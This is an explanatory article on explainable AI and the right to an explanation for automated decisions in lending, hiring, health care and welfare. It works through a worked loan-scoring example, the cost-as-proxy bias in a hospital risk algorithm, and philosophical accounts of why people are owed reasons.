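# Explainable AI and access to the reasons behind automated decisions

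## Automated decisions and what people cannot see in them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, in which software fits a rule to past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra medical care or a benefit payment, sometimes without an official reviewing the result. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, usually learns the outcome, but computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what else she is owed.

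Job applicants often do not know that a machine made the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, spoke to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Recruitment rewired* (2026), it concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that employers must do more to tell candidates about this. The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common the practice is across the labour market. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it thought likely to be automating such decisions. All 16 have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to its notice to applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*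 (2026).

### One loan application from start to finish

A hypothetical lender illustrates the stages. Long before any application arrives, the lender has to choose an outcome to predict. It wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that when she applies. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this unobserved fact as *y*, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if she would not. A lender that knew *y* would lend whenever *y* was 1 and would need no model.

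Since it does not know *y*, the lender collects features, meaning recorded facts about a person that tend to go along with repayment. This lender uses three: income in thousands, debt ratio (debt measured against income) and years in the current job. A model then turns the features into a number. Here the model is a single line:

score = income in thousands − 60 × debt ratio + 4 × years in job

In a machine-learning system, software would set the weights by fitting them to the records of past borrowers. Such a model commonly estimates the probability of repayment, while this one produces points. In both cases, the lender treats applicants with higher numbers as better prospects.

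The lender needs a threshold to turn the number into a decision, and it approves applicants at 30 or more. Raising the threshold excludes some people who would default, but also some who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as an ethical one because it sets how much risk of a wrong decision the lender is willing to accept, which data cannot determine.

The applicant has an income of 38, a recorded debt ratio of 0.40 and 2 years in her job. Her score is 38 − 24 + 8 = 22. She is eight points short, and the lender refuses her.

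In the last stage, the lender sends her a notice, which could contain the whole calculation or only a sentence thanking her for her interest. Unless she has another source, she learns about the earlier stages only from this notice.

Freiesleben and colleagues use the same notation to show how a refusal can be wrong even when the software runs as intended. The lender relies on the feature values in its file, which may be wrong. It also relies on an estimated probability of repayment, because nobody knows the true probability for someone with these features. Even the true probability would not establish whether a particular applicant will repay. A young person with a high salary and little debt is very likely to repay but may still lose her job and default, and some people with poor scores would have paid back every instalment.

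### Where the opacity enters

A system is opaque when a person cannot find out how or why it reached its output. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms working at scale. These arise at different stages of the decision, and addressing one may not address the others.

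A lender may treat every stage of an automated decision as a trade secret, including the outcome it chooses to predict, its list of features, its weights and its threshold, and may then send a notice that mentions none of them. For the loan applicant, secrecy is nearly the whole problem, because the formula has only three terms and she could check the result by hand if the lender included the formula in the letter.

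Lack of expertise starts to matter once the institution has disclosed something. In this application, income adds 38 points and debt removes 24. Someone reading the loan formula for the first time might still conclude that debt counts for far more than income, because the formula multiplies income by 1 and the debt ratio, which is normally a small fraction, by 60. Readers have many more chances to misread the documentation of a real system, with its sampling methods and error measures, than this one line of arithmetic.

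Complexity is an obstacle at the model stage. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, a model that passes the features through many layers of adjustable calculations. The effect of the debt ratio might then depend on the applicant's income, her postcode and several hundred other entries at once, so the lender would have no single weight of 60 to report. Even if the lender published every number in the network and the applicant had a degree in statistics, she would still have trouble saying why it refused her, and so would its developers. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, observes that even the most expertly trained people may fail to grasp such an algorithm in full detail.

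Vaassen also defines opacity relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. The lender's formula is therefore transparent to its own analyst and opaque to the applicant. By a causal explanation he means, roughly, a fact that, if changed while the other causes stayed the same, would change the outcome or its probability. He points out that grasping such an explanation does not require full knowledge of the mechanism. For example, a person can understand what a volume control does without understanding its circuit. If he is right, a model too complex to follow need not be opaque in the way that matters to a decision subject, provided that somebody can establish which changes to the inputs affect the outcome and tell her. Whether anybody can do so reliably is a separate and important question.

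### The system's worldview

The applicant cannot see the system's worldview, which is what the system treats as relevant about people: the outcome it predicts, the categories it sorts them into, the associations it has learned, and its thresholds. The loan formula distinguishes people only by income, debt ratio and years in their job. An increase of 0.10 in the debt ratio lowers the score by 6 points, as much as 6 thousand more in income or another year and a half in the same job would raise it. The threshold for getting a loan is 30 points. The formula does not take into account why the applicant has been in her job for only two years. Her score is 22 whether she left her last job to nurse a parent or was dismissed for theft.

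A system's "worldview" here means which differences between people change its output and which do not. The word can mislead because it suggests that the system believes something. When a hiring committee says it rejected a candidate for unconvincing references, it is reporting what its members thought. Vaassen notes that many philosophers deny that current algorithms have such beliefs and intentions, and this use of the word doesn't require them to. People determine most of a system's worldview by choosing the outcome and the threshold and deciding what to record, and the rest comes from fitting the model to past data.

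A system's worldview also doesn't have to be written down. Vaassen imagines a recruitment algorithm in which good reference letters raise a candidate's chances, although no line of code mentions reference letters. An institution can therefore be honestly unable to state the worldview of a system it owns. This cannot happen with the loan formula, which is one way that example is simpler than real cases.

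### A well-known case of the wrong outcome

The outcome it is designed to predict is probably the part of an automated system that people subject to its decisions are least likely to ask about. They may want to know which facts about them counted, but they seldom think to ask what those facts were supposed to predict, because the institution appears to have told them already.

The best-documented example comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They had access that outside researchers rarely get to a proprietary system,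 including its inputs, its outputs and the outcome it predicted, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

The software used ordinary insurance data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. The developers had left race out. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The score predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, although the hospital wanted to identify medical need.

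The score predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues counted an average of 4.8 chronic conditions among Black patients and 3.8 among White patients with the same score. At any given number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so they received lower scores than equally sick White patients. The researchers link the lower costs to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to how doctors and Black patients interact.

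To gauge the size of the effect, they used the records to simulate replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation measures how far the scores diverged from patients' actual illness, but doesn't predict how the patients would have fared.

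The team also trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the outcome they predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors had the final say over many enrolments but made up little of the difference. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from within each band of scores.

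Suppose a Black patient just below the cut-off receives everything people usually ask for in the name of transparency: the full list of features, her score and the threshold. She would find no mistake in any of it. It would also be true to tell her that her low past spending had held her score down. To find the fault, she would have to know that "risk" meant expense, and then compare the health of thousands of other patients.

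*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre, so it is debatable how far they generalise. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the algorithm typical of its industry. Their view has some support, since the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list "target-construct mismatch", a gap between what an institution can measure and what it cares about, among the recurring shortcomings of predictive decision systems. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, mention pupils' grades predicted from their school's past results, and reoffending predicted from criminal records in heavily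 policed neighbourhoods.

Institutions can look for the mismatch themselves. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a statistical tool called AEquity could identify the least distorted outcome in a dataset that used cost as a proxy for need, using the records of 1,024 patients. But the method needs data on several candidate outcomes for every patient, and no single patient has that data.

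### Four things an explanation might be for

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused may mean any of several things. Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that an explanation can serve, and there is good reason to add a fourth.

She may want assurance that the lender is justified in using this system on anyone. That depends on whether, across all applicants, the score predicts repayment, the three features are legitimate grounds for a decision, and the errors fall evenly. Her own numbers have little bearing on it. According to Huang and Grote, experts must answer these questions through validation and auditing, and the public is entitled to hear that they have done so.

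Or she may want recourse, meaning steps she can take to get a better decision in future. She accepts the refusal as correct and asks how to change her situation, and the lender might tell her that an income of 46 would have brought her to 30. Freiesleben and colleagues add that recourse worth having changes whether she would repay the loan as well as her score. In the hospital case, where the score was built to predict the wrong outcome, a patient who asked how to raise her score would have had to run up larger medical bills.

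An applicant who contests a decision already made argues that it was a mistake because she would have repaid. She wants grounds for having it reviewed or reversed, which might include a wrong figure in her file. The advice about an income of 46 does not help her, because it gives her no evidence that 22 was the wrong score. Huang and Grote note that the burden of proof also shifts to her. The developers and the lender have to show that a model is reliable, but a person who contests a decision has to detect the error herself.

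Finally, she may want an explanation that makes sense to her. This purpose is not on Huang and Grote's list, which they do not claim is complete. A person who does not intend to reapply or appeal can still be troubled by a refusal she cannot understand, and "your score was 22" does not help much. She wants to know how the lender saw her, in terms she can connect with her own life.

The main views of what the refused applicant is owed differ over which of these purposes matters most and who could serve it. In a 2022 defence of a right to explanation that Huang and Grote call influential, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need reasons so they can represent their interests to decision-makers and adapt their conduct to the rules. A related view is that people need reasons to make sense of what happens to them, whether or not they can do anything about it. Sceptics answer that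 an institution need not give each person reasons if it can show by testing and audits that its system is accurate and fair. Much XAI research assumes that separate methods, applied after the decision, can supply the reasons even when the model is too complex to follow, while other researchers hold that the model making the decision should itself be understandable. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a refused applicant most needs evidence that the decision was wrong and a way to use that evidence.

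## The view that people are owed reasons to defend their interests

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people reasons because people need reasons to look after their own interests. She starts with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge and execute him a year later. He cannot answer the accusation, and he could not have avoided it, because he never learns the rules. She finds a milder version in Washington, D.C., which used a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. One maths teacher asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

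The argument has four steps. People have a weighty and widespread interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. Opaque institutions threaten that interest. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do. The burden of providing explanations is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a rule that imposed it.

She needs all four because she follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what people and institutions may choose to do. These limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people, so each one needs a justification. A right also gives a single person a complaint that the general benefit does not automatically outweigh. In *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, she says that an individual can object to a violation of her rights even if the system is better overall.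 The right she defends also requires the decision-maker to answer, because if people were merely free to ask, the lender could decide whom to tell.

### What informed self-advocacy consists of

Informed self-advocacy is a group of abilities to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. One part is planning, often over years, which requires people to know the rules. If the loan applicant had known that the lender counted debt and time in a job, she might have paid off some debt or stayed in her job longer before applying. Another part is getting mistakes and unfairness corrected after a decision. Vredenburgh also includes having a say in what the rules are. She points out that planning depends on correction, since it makes little sense to spend three years earning a qualification if the institution may misread the application and never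 fix the error.

People have this interest because they live under hierarchical institutions, in which some people set the standards and have discretion in applying them. Those in charge know little about the lives of the people they judge, who in turn know little about the rules. Vredenburgh accepts that hierarchies do a great deal of good and that not every difference in power calls for a burdensome remedy. Her argument covers hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, because these institutions exercise coercive power or distribute goods that matter for justice. On a common view, punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the law, and she extends this idea to other unavoidable institutions. Likewise, competition for scarce benefits is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out the criteria.

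It is debatable whether a single bank is unavoidable in this sense, since the refused applicant can try another lender, which may score her differently. If every lender in the country used the same formula, she could not escape it, and her claim to know it would be much stronger. Vredenburgh similarly notes that personalised explanations matter less in a society that requires banks to use several scoring models.

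The same power and complexity that make self-advocacy important threaten it by making decisions opaque. Her argument also applies to bureaucracies, which were hard to understand long before computers. Automation adds new forms of the problem, as when work platforms automatically remove people whose customer ratings fall below a certain level.

### The case of Kyle Behm

Vredenburgh's main example of why people need explanations is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, although nobody at his previous jobs had complained about his behaviour since then. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint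 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, claiming that the companies had discriminated by using the tests.

To object, Behm had to know that he had failed the test and suspect that his result reflected his illness rather than his ability to do the work. Someone also had to know that this might be unlawful and where to complain. The employers never explained their decisions to him. He learned his result by luck, from a friend, and he had a lawyer in the family.

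Behm's case seems at first to count against Vredenburgh's view, because he was able to file a formal complaint with a piece of evidence and no explanation, and evidence is easier for institutions to produce. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained. She thinks people without expertise often cannot tell that a criterion is objectionable. For example, an applicant who hears that her credit score cost her the job is unlikely to know that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores show this. She could dispute the employer's reason if the employer had to state it.

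This argument works well for the credit score but less well for Behm himself. His father complained without any explanation from the employers, so other applicants in Behm's position most obviously lack a lawyer. The claim that most of them would have stayed silent is plausible but has no data behind it. Vredenburgh's view can accommodate much of this criticism, because the right she ends up defending includes free experts and advocates. She also says in a footnote that the case does not show that employers must explain all or most of their decisions, and she allows in the Stanford HAI interview that rejected job applicants may be owed only the broad outlines.

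### Rules and their rationale

An explanation can give the decision-maker's motives, the causes of an outcome, or the reasons that justify it. Vredenburgh works out which kind of explanation people have a right to by considering what each part of self-advocacy requires.

People who want to challenge a decision or comment on a rule need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. She calls this a rule-based normative explanation. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rules, asking only whether internet providers should treat all data equally would have been little use, because many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider. American agencies therefore have to publish the reasons for a proposed rule along with the rule.

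People who want to plan need to know both the rules and the causal generalisations, facts about what usually brings about the outcome the institution wants. A lender, which wants repayment, might tell the applicant that it looks at income, debt and time in the job because these correlate with repayment, and that people who reduce their debts before borrowing are generally more likely to repay. It would not have to tell her how much more income would have got her the loan. Vredenburgh explicitly distinguishes her proposal from explanations that link a model's inputs to its outputs.

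She prefers facts about the real outcome partly because they discourage gaming. If a ranking of universities uses recreational facilities as a proxy for student welfare, a university can climb it by building a gym that leaves its students no better off. Advice about what improves welfare doesn't have this drawback.

The demand for a rationale could also have helped expose the fault in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. To justify its rule, a hospital would have had to say that it ranked patients by cost because it took cost to reflect medical need. A patient, or someone advising her, could then have investigated that questionable assumption.

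### Why the cost might be tolerable

An explanation has to be both true and understandable to be useful, and these requirements can conflict. A detailed account of a complex system may help only experts, while a simple one may leave out what mattered. Tailoring explanations to each person might solve this, but it would take a lot of staff time and require the institution to collect a lot of information about people.

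Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people a general description of their rules and free access to experts who can help them use it. For a complex model, developers can train a simpler model with readable rules to imitate it, then check on new cases whether the two give the same outputs. A lender can then keep using the complex model to make decisions and use the simpler one to explain them. She adds that the law already requires reasons in several areas. For example, US creditors must give consumers the principal reasons for refusing them credit.

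The legal examples show that institutions can bear the burden of giving reasons, but not that the reasons are any good. The simple model may also misdescribe the complex one. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a misleading explanation can create an illusion of understanding and leave more room for unfair decisions. The philosopher Elanor Taylor is more pessimistic, arguing in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that what people want from such explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

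For Vredenburgh, whether an institution may use a complex model depends on the stakes. She does not ban such models in general, since she thinks accurate ones can help to distribute benefits fairly. But when an institution imposes serious harms, or distributes things people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to follow the rules. Her right therefore forbids the use of some systems altogether. When an institution distributes important benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that it leaves competitors on an equal footing. In that case, the free expert could be an AI system that answers questions, with human advisers kept for appeals.

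### Related arguments from autonomy, agency and trust

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions from different starting points, and they do not all ask for the same information.

Vaassen starts from personal autonomy, which he understands as the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects government employees better than any human team or rival algorithm. The government is accountable for the system's mistakes, and rejected applicants can have a different procedure reconsider them. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs applicants' answers to its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work on her grades or go abroad on an exchange, or how much of the rest of her life to give up for either. Vaassen thinks this undermines her autonomy even if GOV-1 never makes a mistake about her. He adds that she is less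 responsible for the outcome because she had no reliable way to act on her intentions.

This is close to the forward-looking part of self-advocacy, but Vaassen focuses on which changes in the input would change the output. He would leave out fragile patterns, such as a detail of a Twitter handle that slightly helps one narrow group of applicants. He also thinks people should be given several realistic options, since what is easy for one person may be impossible for another. The lender could tell the applicant that she would have qualified with an income of 46, a debt ratio of 0.26 or two more years in her job. This would help her plan her next application more than a general remark about debt and repayment would, but it wouldn't show her whether the formula is justified.

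Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham also appeal to autonomy, but they distinguish acting from understanding. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a chapter of their 2021 book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, they describe Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after a 2015 accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her apartment complex screened him with a product called CrimSAFE. It reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome, even to the manager who turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but his mother could not dispute the record because she did not know what was in it.

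Arroyo's practical agency, her ability to act effectively on her values, gives her a claim to information that would help her correct or limit the damage. A person has this kind of claim only if the system has restricted what they can do and heavily affects an important part of their life. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors or purports to judge people by things they are responsible for.

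Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo has a claim to information even when she can no longer change anything. They base it on cognitive agency, their term for the ability to judge for oneself what to believe about one's situation and how to feel about it. She needs less technical detail for this, and it might be enough to know that an automated check was behind the refusal and took no account of her son's condition. Vredenburgh's argument doesn't obviously cover this claim, because Arroyo would not be using the information to plan or appeal. Other considerations, such as a company's interest in privacy, can outweigh both claims. Rubel and colleagues also defend a claim to have false data corrected. Their example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose background report contained another Catherine Taylor's drug charge. She found the error, but one of the companies spreading false information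 about her had a policy of not changing records when people reported mistakes.

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin with consent. When a company asks to use a person's data, it tells her beforehand what it will do, and she agrees on that basis. With machine learning, the company often cannot say in advance what it will infer or how it will use the data later, so her consent is not fully informed. Kim and Routledge borrow an idea from Onora O'Neill's work on medical ethics and treat the request for consent as an invitation to trust. By asking for her trust, the company commits itself to answering for what it does afterwards, and its readiness to explain is evidence that it intends to keep that commitment.

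The company therefore owes two kinds of explanation. It owes a remedial explanation to people it has harmed or wronged. Kim and Routledge give the example of Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019 and received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, denied that it based decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge argue that she was owed more than a general denial, including an account of which of her characteristics had been used. The company also owes an updating explanation, on request, to anyone whose data it uses, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. People often need an explanation to find out whether anyone has wronged them, which is a problem for the remedial duty that the updating duty partly solves.

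The trust argument applies to people who have no decision to plan for or dispute, including those whose data only helped to train a model. But Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. The right is therefore weaker against tax offices and benefits agencies, which often do not need permission to process someone's records. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for these institutions, which people cannot avoid.

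### Whether each decision needs its own explanation

Published rules can give people much of the information they need to defend their interests. Vredenburgh's best example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Someone with seasonal work therefore appeared to be earning money in fortnights when she earned none, and the government mistakenly sent her a debt notice. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such errors without detailed information about how the system had produced their own notices.

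However, these people already had the other facts they needed. They knew from the notice what the government claimed they owed, and they knew when they had worked. The loan applicant knows less. If the lender published its exact formula, she could put in her own figures, and if her true debt ratio was 0.26 or lower, she would see that the refusal must be a mistake. A general statement that the lender considers income, debt and time in the job, which is about as much as Vredenburgh requires, would not reveal this. To find the mistake, she would have to see that her file listed the ratio as 0.40. Similarly, a full description of how CrimSAFE selects records would not have told Arroyo which record to dispute.

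So the argument seems to require information about the individual case as well as a published rulebook, at least when the complaint is that an institution misapplied its rules. The facts in the person's file, with the rules and their rationale, would often be enough. The argument does not require a full account of how the system reached each decision.

Expert advocates cannot replace that information, because they would need it too. Vredenburgh quotes an Indiana state senator describing what happened when the state automated its welfare applications. People received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Before, they could ask a caseworker which document or signature was missing. Caseworkers could help because they knew the system and could find out what was wrong with a particular application.

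Advocates, however, can see patterns that no individual letter would show. If many people like Behm reported their rejections to the same advocate, she might notice that employers were systematically excluding them. US discrimination law already works partly in this way. If an employer hires members of a protected group at no more than about 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group, the EEOC treats this as a warning sign, and the employer may then have to justify its procedure. Pooling cases is probably more effective against this kind of unfairness than giving everyone a better explanation. For similar reasons, Vredenburgh lets the amount of personal detail vary, asking for more in loan decisions where credit strongly affects people's prospects.

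### Whether self-advocacy is the right foundation

If reasons matter because people can use them, it is unclear what an institution owes someone who is too ill to appeal or has no right of appeal. Her claim might rest more fundamentally on how the institution treated her when it made the decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what they believe about a person and how they act towards her. They argue that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and that this is a weighty reason against opaque systems. On such a view, the lender may have wronged the applicant before it wrote to her, and even an excellent letter might not put that right.

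Vredenburgh has some room to accept this. She ties the value of self-advocacy to the legitimacy and fairness of institutions as well as to its results, and says that its importance comes partly from a concern about arbitrary decisions. A person who cannot speak for herself can still have a complaint against arbitrary power, and an advocate could make it for her. Vredenburgh also told Stanford HAI that the most important question is sometimes whether anyone should have built the system at all.

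Vredenburgh also recognises that explanations can be the wrong remedy. Someone who learns why the state refused them a benefit cannot get the refusal overturned unless there is an appeals process. And if a society has very few routes to a good job, advice on how to satisfy the gatekeepers becomes extremely valuable, but she thinks it may be better to create more routes so that people depend less on that advice.

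## The view that people need reasons to make sense of what happens to them

People can want to know why something happened to them even when the answer would change nothing. Relatives of murder victims, for example, have described their frustration when the justice system limited what they could learn about an unsolved killing. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, argue that automated decisions can cause a related, though often much milder, pain. Their argument also applies to people who will never appeal or reapply and so have no use for informed self-advocacy.

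### How people make sense of an event

Rebera and colleagues take their account of sense-making from psychology. People have expectations about how things usually go and how others ought to treat them, and they rarely notice these expectations until something violates one. Psychologists call these expectations global meaning and a person's understanding of a particular event situational meaning. An event makes sense to her when the two fit. When they clash, she can revise her understanding of the event to fit her expectations (assimilation) or revise her expectations to fit the event (accommodation).

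Suppose the loan applicant thinks that lenders approve careful borrowers and that she is one. After the refusal, she might decide that the lender had a wrong figure in her file, which would let her keep both beliefs. Or she might conclude that carefulness matters less to lenders than she had thought. A notice without reasons gives her no way to choose between these conclusions.

An explanation often helps people make sense of what happens to them, but making sense of an event is different from explaining it. People sometimes make sense of an event by calling it bad luck, which hardly explains it. This is harder when another person caused the harm, because people then look for a motive. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that her family wanted to forgive but didn't know whom to forgive.

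Hermeneutic harm is the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of an event in one's life. ("Hermeneutic" means related to interpretation.) Rebera and colleagues class it as a secondary harm, meaning that it arises from trying to deal with an earlier event. If someone is mugged, the mugging is the primary harm and any lasting trauma is secondary. For the loan applicant, the primary harm is going without the loan, and the secondary harm would be months of wondering why the lender turned her down.

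A system can cause this secondary harm while working as its designers intended, with accurate data and no bias, because the harm arises when what happened differs from what the person expected. The original event doesn't have to be bad for the person. A refusal might save an applicant from a debt she could never have repaid and still trouble her for a long time.

Rebera and colleagues claim only that this can happen. They argue from invented cases and give no figures for how often automated decisions leave people in this state. They also accept that people dismiss many minor harms and that not everyone looks for meaning after a bad event, so their argument is strongest for decisions with serious consequences.

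### Two cases in which reasons would help

In their first case, a multinational company summarily rejects a highly qualified applicant. When he asks why, the human resources team tells him that an AI system screened his CV using a massive number of weighted data points. Nobody can tell him which data points it used or how it weighed them. He had assumed that a company would need a good reason to turn down such a strong application, and he cannot find out whether this one had one.

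In the second case, a small business owner applies for a bank loan with very positive financial reports and letters of commitment from her suppliers. An AI system rejects her application, and the bank emails her an "AI Decision Report". The report is a huge file in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and she isn't sure how to open it. The bank's IT team then goes through it with her. They can point to many of the features the model used and to some of its weights and thresholds, but they can't tell her how any part of her application affected the decision. The bank has disclosed far more than the multinational did, but she still doesn't know why it refused her. The report was suited to helping the bank check the decision against its own standards.

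Rebera and colleagues think explanation methods could plausibly resolve both cases. The company could use a model simple enough to interpret or add a tool that explains a complex one. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so the bank could tell the business owner what would have got her the loan.

They are also unsure how far this will work in practice. Current tools only approximate how a complex model reached its output, and it may be hard to tell even whether the model used a factor that the person thinks is important. A badly chosen explanation could make things worse by showing people how little they can understand of the decisions that affect them.

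### Where a full explanation is not enough

In the third case, a bank manager instead invites the business owner in, explains the refusal using the details of her application, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. The owner may come to terms with the refusal even if she still thinks the bank's criteria are unfair. This is partly because the manager's manner shows her that the bank takes her seriously.

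Software could give many of the same answers, perhaps in conversational language. Rebera and colleagues doubt that it could do everything people expect of someone giving them bad news, partly because any concern it appeared to show might be insincere. If they are right, institutions would have to keep some of the staff that automation was supposed to replace. They cite the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who accepts this where people's rights, opportunities and wellbeing are at stake.

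In the last two cases, the reasons themselves are the problem. A self-driving car calculates that stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing would cause a pile-up behind it, so it hits the pedestrian as the safest option overall. An autonomous weapon fires into a crowd of civilians to kill a military leader it has identified with low confidence. It kills hundreds of people, but not the leader. Even if the injured pedestrian and the relatives of the dead learned exactly how each system reached its decision, they could not reconcile it with their belief that nobody should deliberately sacrifice them or the people they love.

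Explanation methods can therefore relieve the pain that comes from not knowing or not understanding. They cannot fully make up for disrespectful treatment or reconcile people to reasons they find unacceptable. For example, a loan applicant who left her last job to nurse a parent could understand perfectly that the lender had marked her down for having only two years in her current job, and still find this senseless. The lender might then need to change its rule. In other cases, the person's expectations may have been unreasonable, and Rebera and colleagues accept that she may have to adjust them. They also suggest setting up bodies to give people therapeutic, legal or financial support.

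### Wrongs that people cannot recognise alone

Sometimes people cannot make sense of an experience because their society has not given them the means. The philosopher Miranda Fricker called this hermeneutical injustice in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, an American woman who experienced sexual harassment before anyone had a name for it. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2024), Milano and Prunkl stress how the name came about. Lin Farley, who worked at Cornell University, compared experiences of unwanted sexual advances with the students in her seminar. They recognised a common pattern and eventually coined the term "sexual harassment". Wood came to understand what had happened to her after she spoke to Farley.

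Fricker counts a gap like this as an injustice only if it results from the marginalisation of a group the person belongs to. In Wood's case, women had been shut out of shaping the concepts everyone used. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, objects that this condition cannot properly account for one of Fricker's own main examples, so how widely the term applies is disputed.

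Milano and Prunkl argue that algorithmic profiling, the automated inference of facts about a person from her data, prevents the kind of comparison that helped Wood. Everyone in a seminar room hears the same talk and knows who else is there, but each viewer on a video platform sees recommendations chosen for her and cannot see what the platform shows anyone else. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation epistemic fragmentation. People who cannot compare their experiences have trouble noticing that they share a problem, and are unlikely to name it or demand a fix. Since algorithmic discrimination mostly affects already disadvantaged groups, Milano and Prunkl conclude that fragmentation does these groups an injustice.

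In online job advertising, for example, researchers found that setting the gender to "female" on Google's ad settings page led to fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. A woman who sees only low-paid jobs knows what sex discrimination is, but she has no reason to think it is happening to her, because she cannot see what men are shown. Fragmentation can also stop people from forming such a concept. Some systems sort people into machine-generated categories that match no familiar social group, so the people a system treats badly may not realise that they form a group. Even when users of a social network name a problem, they have little say over the categories that the platform's moderators apply.

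The hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports the argument, since researchers rather than patients raised the alarm. However, Milano and Prunkl analyse only online personalisation in detail, and they acknowledge that the internet has made it much easier for people in marginalised groups to find one another. Refused borrowers could compare their letters on a forum, but they would learn only what the letters contained, not how well people with similar scores had repaid their loans.

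Milano and Prunkl suggest mostly collective remedies, including searchable archives of the content that platforms show to different groups, better access to data for researchers, and less personalised targeting.

### The case of drug-monitoring scores

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) applies Fricker's idea to American health care. US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and Bamboo Health's NarxCare software produces scores meant to show a patient's risk of misusing opioids or overdosing. More than half the states used NarxCare in 2023, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* compares the software's influence on prescribing to a credit score's influence on loan terms.

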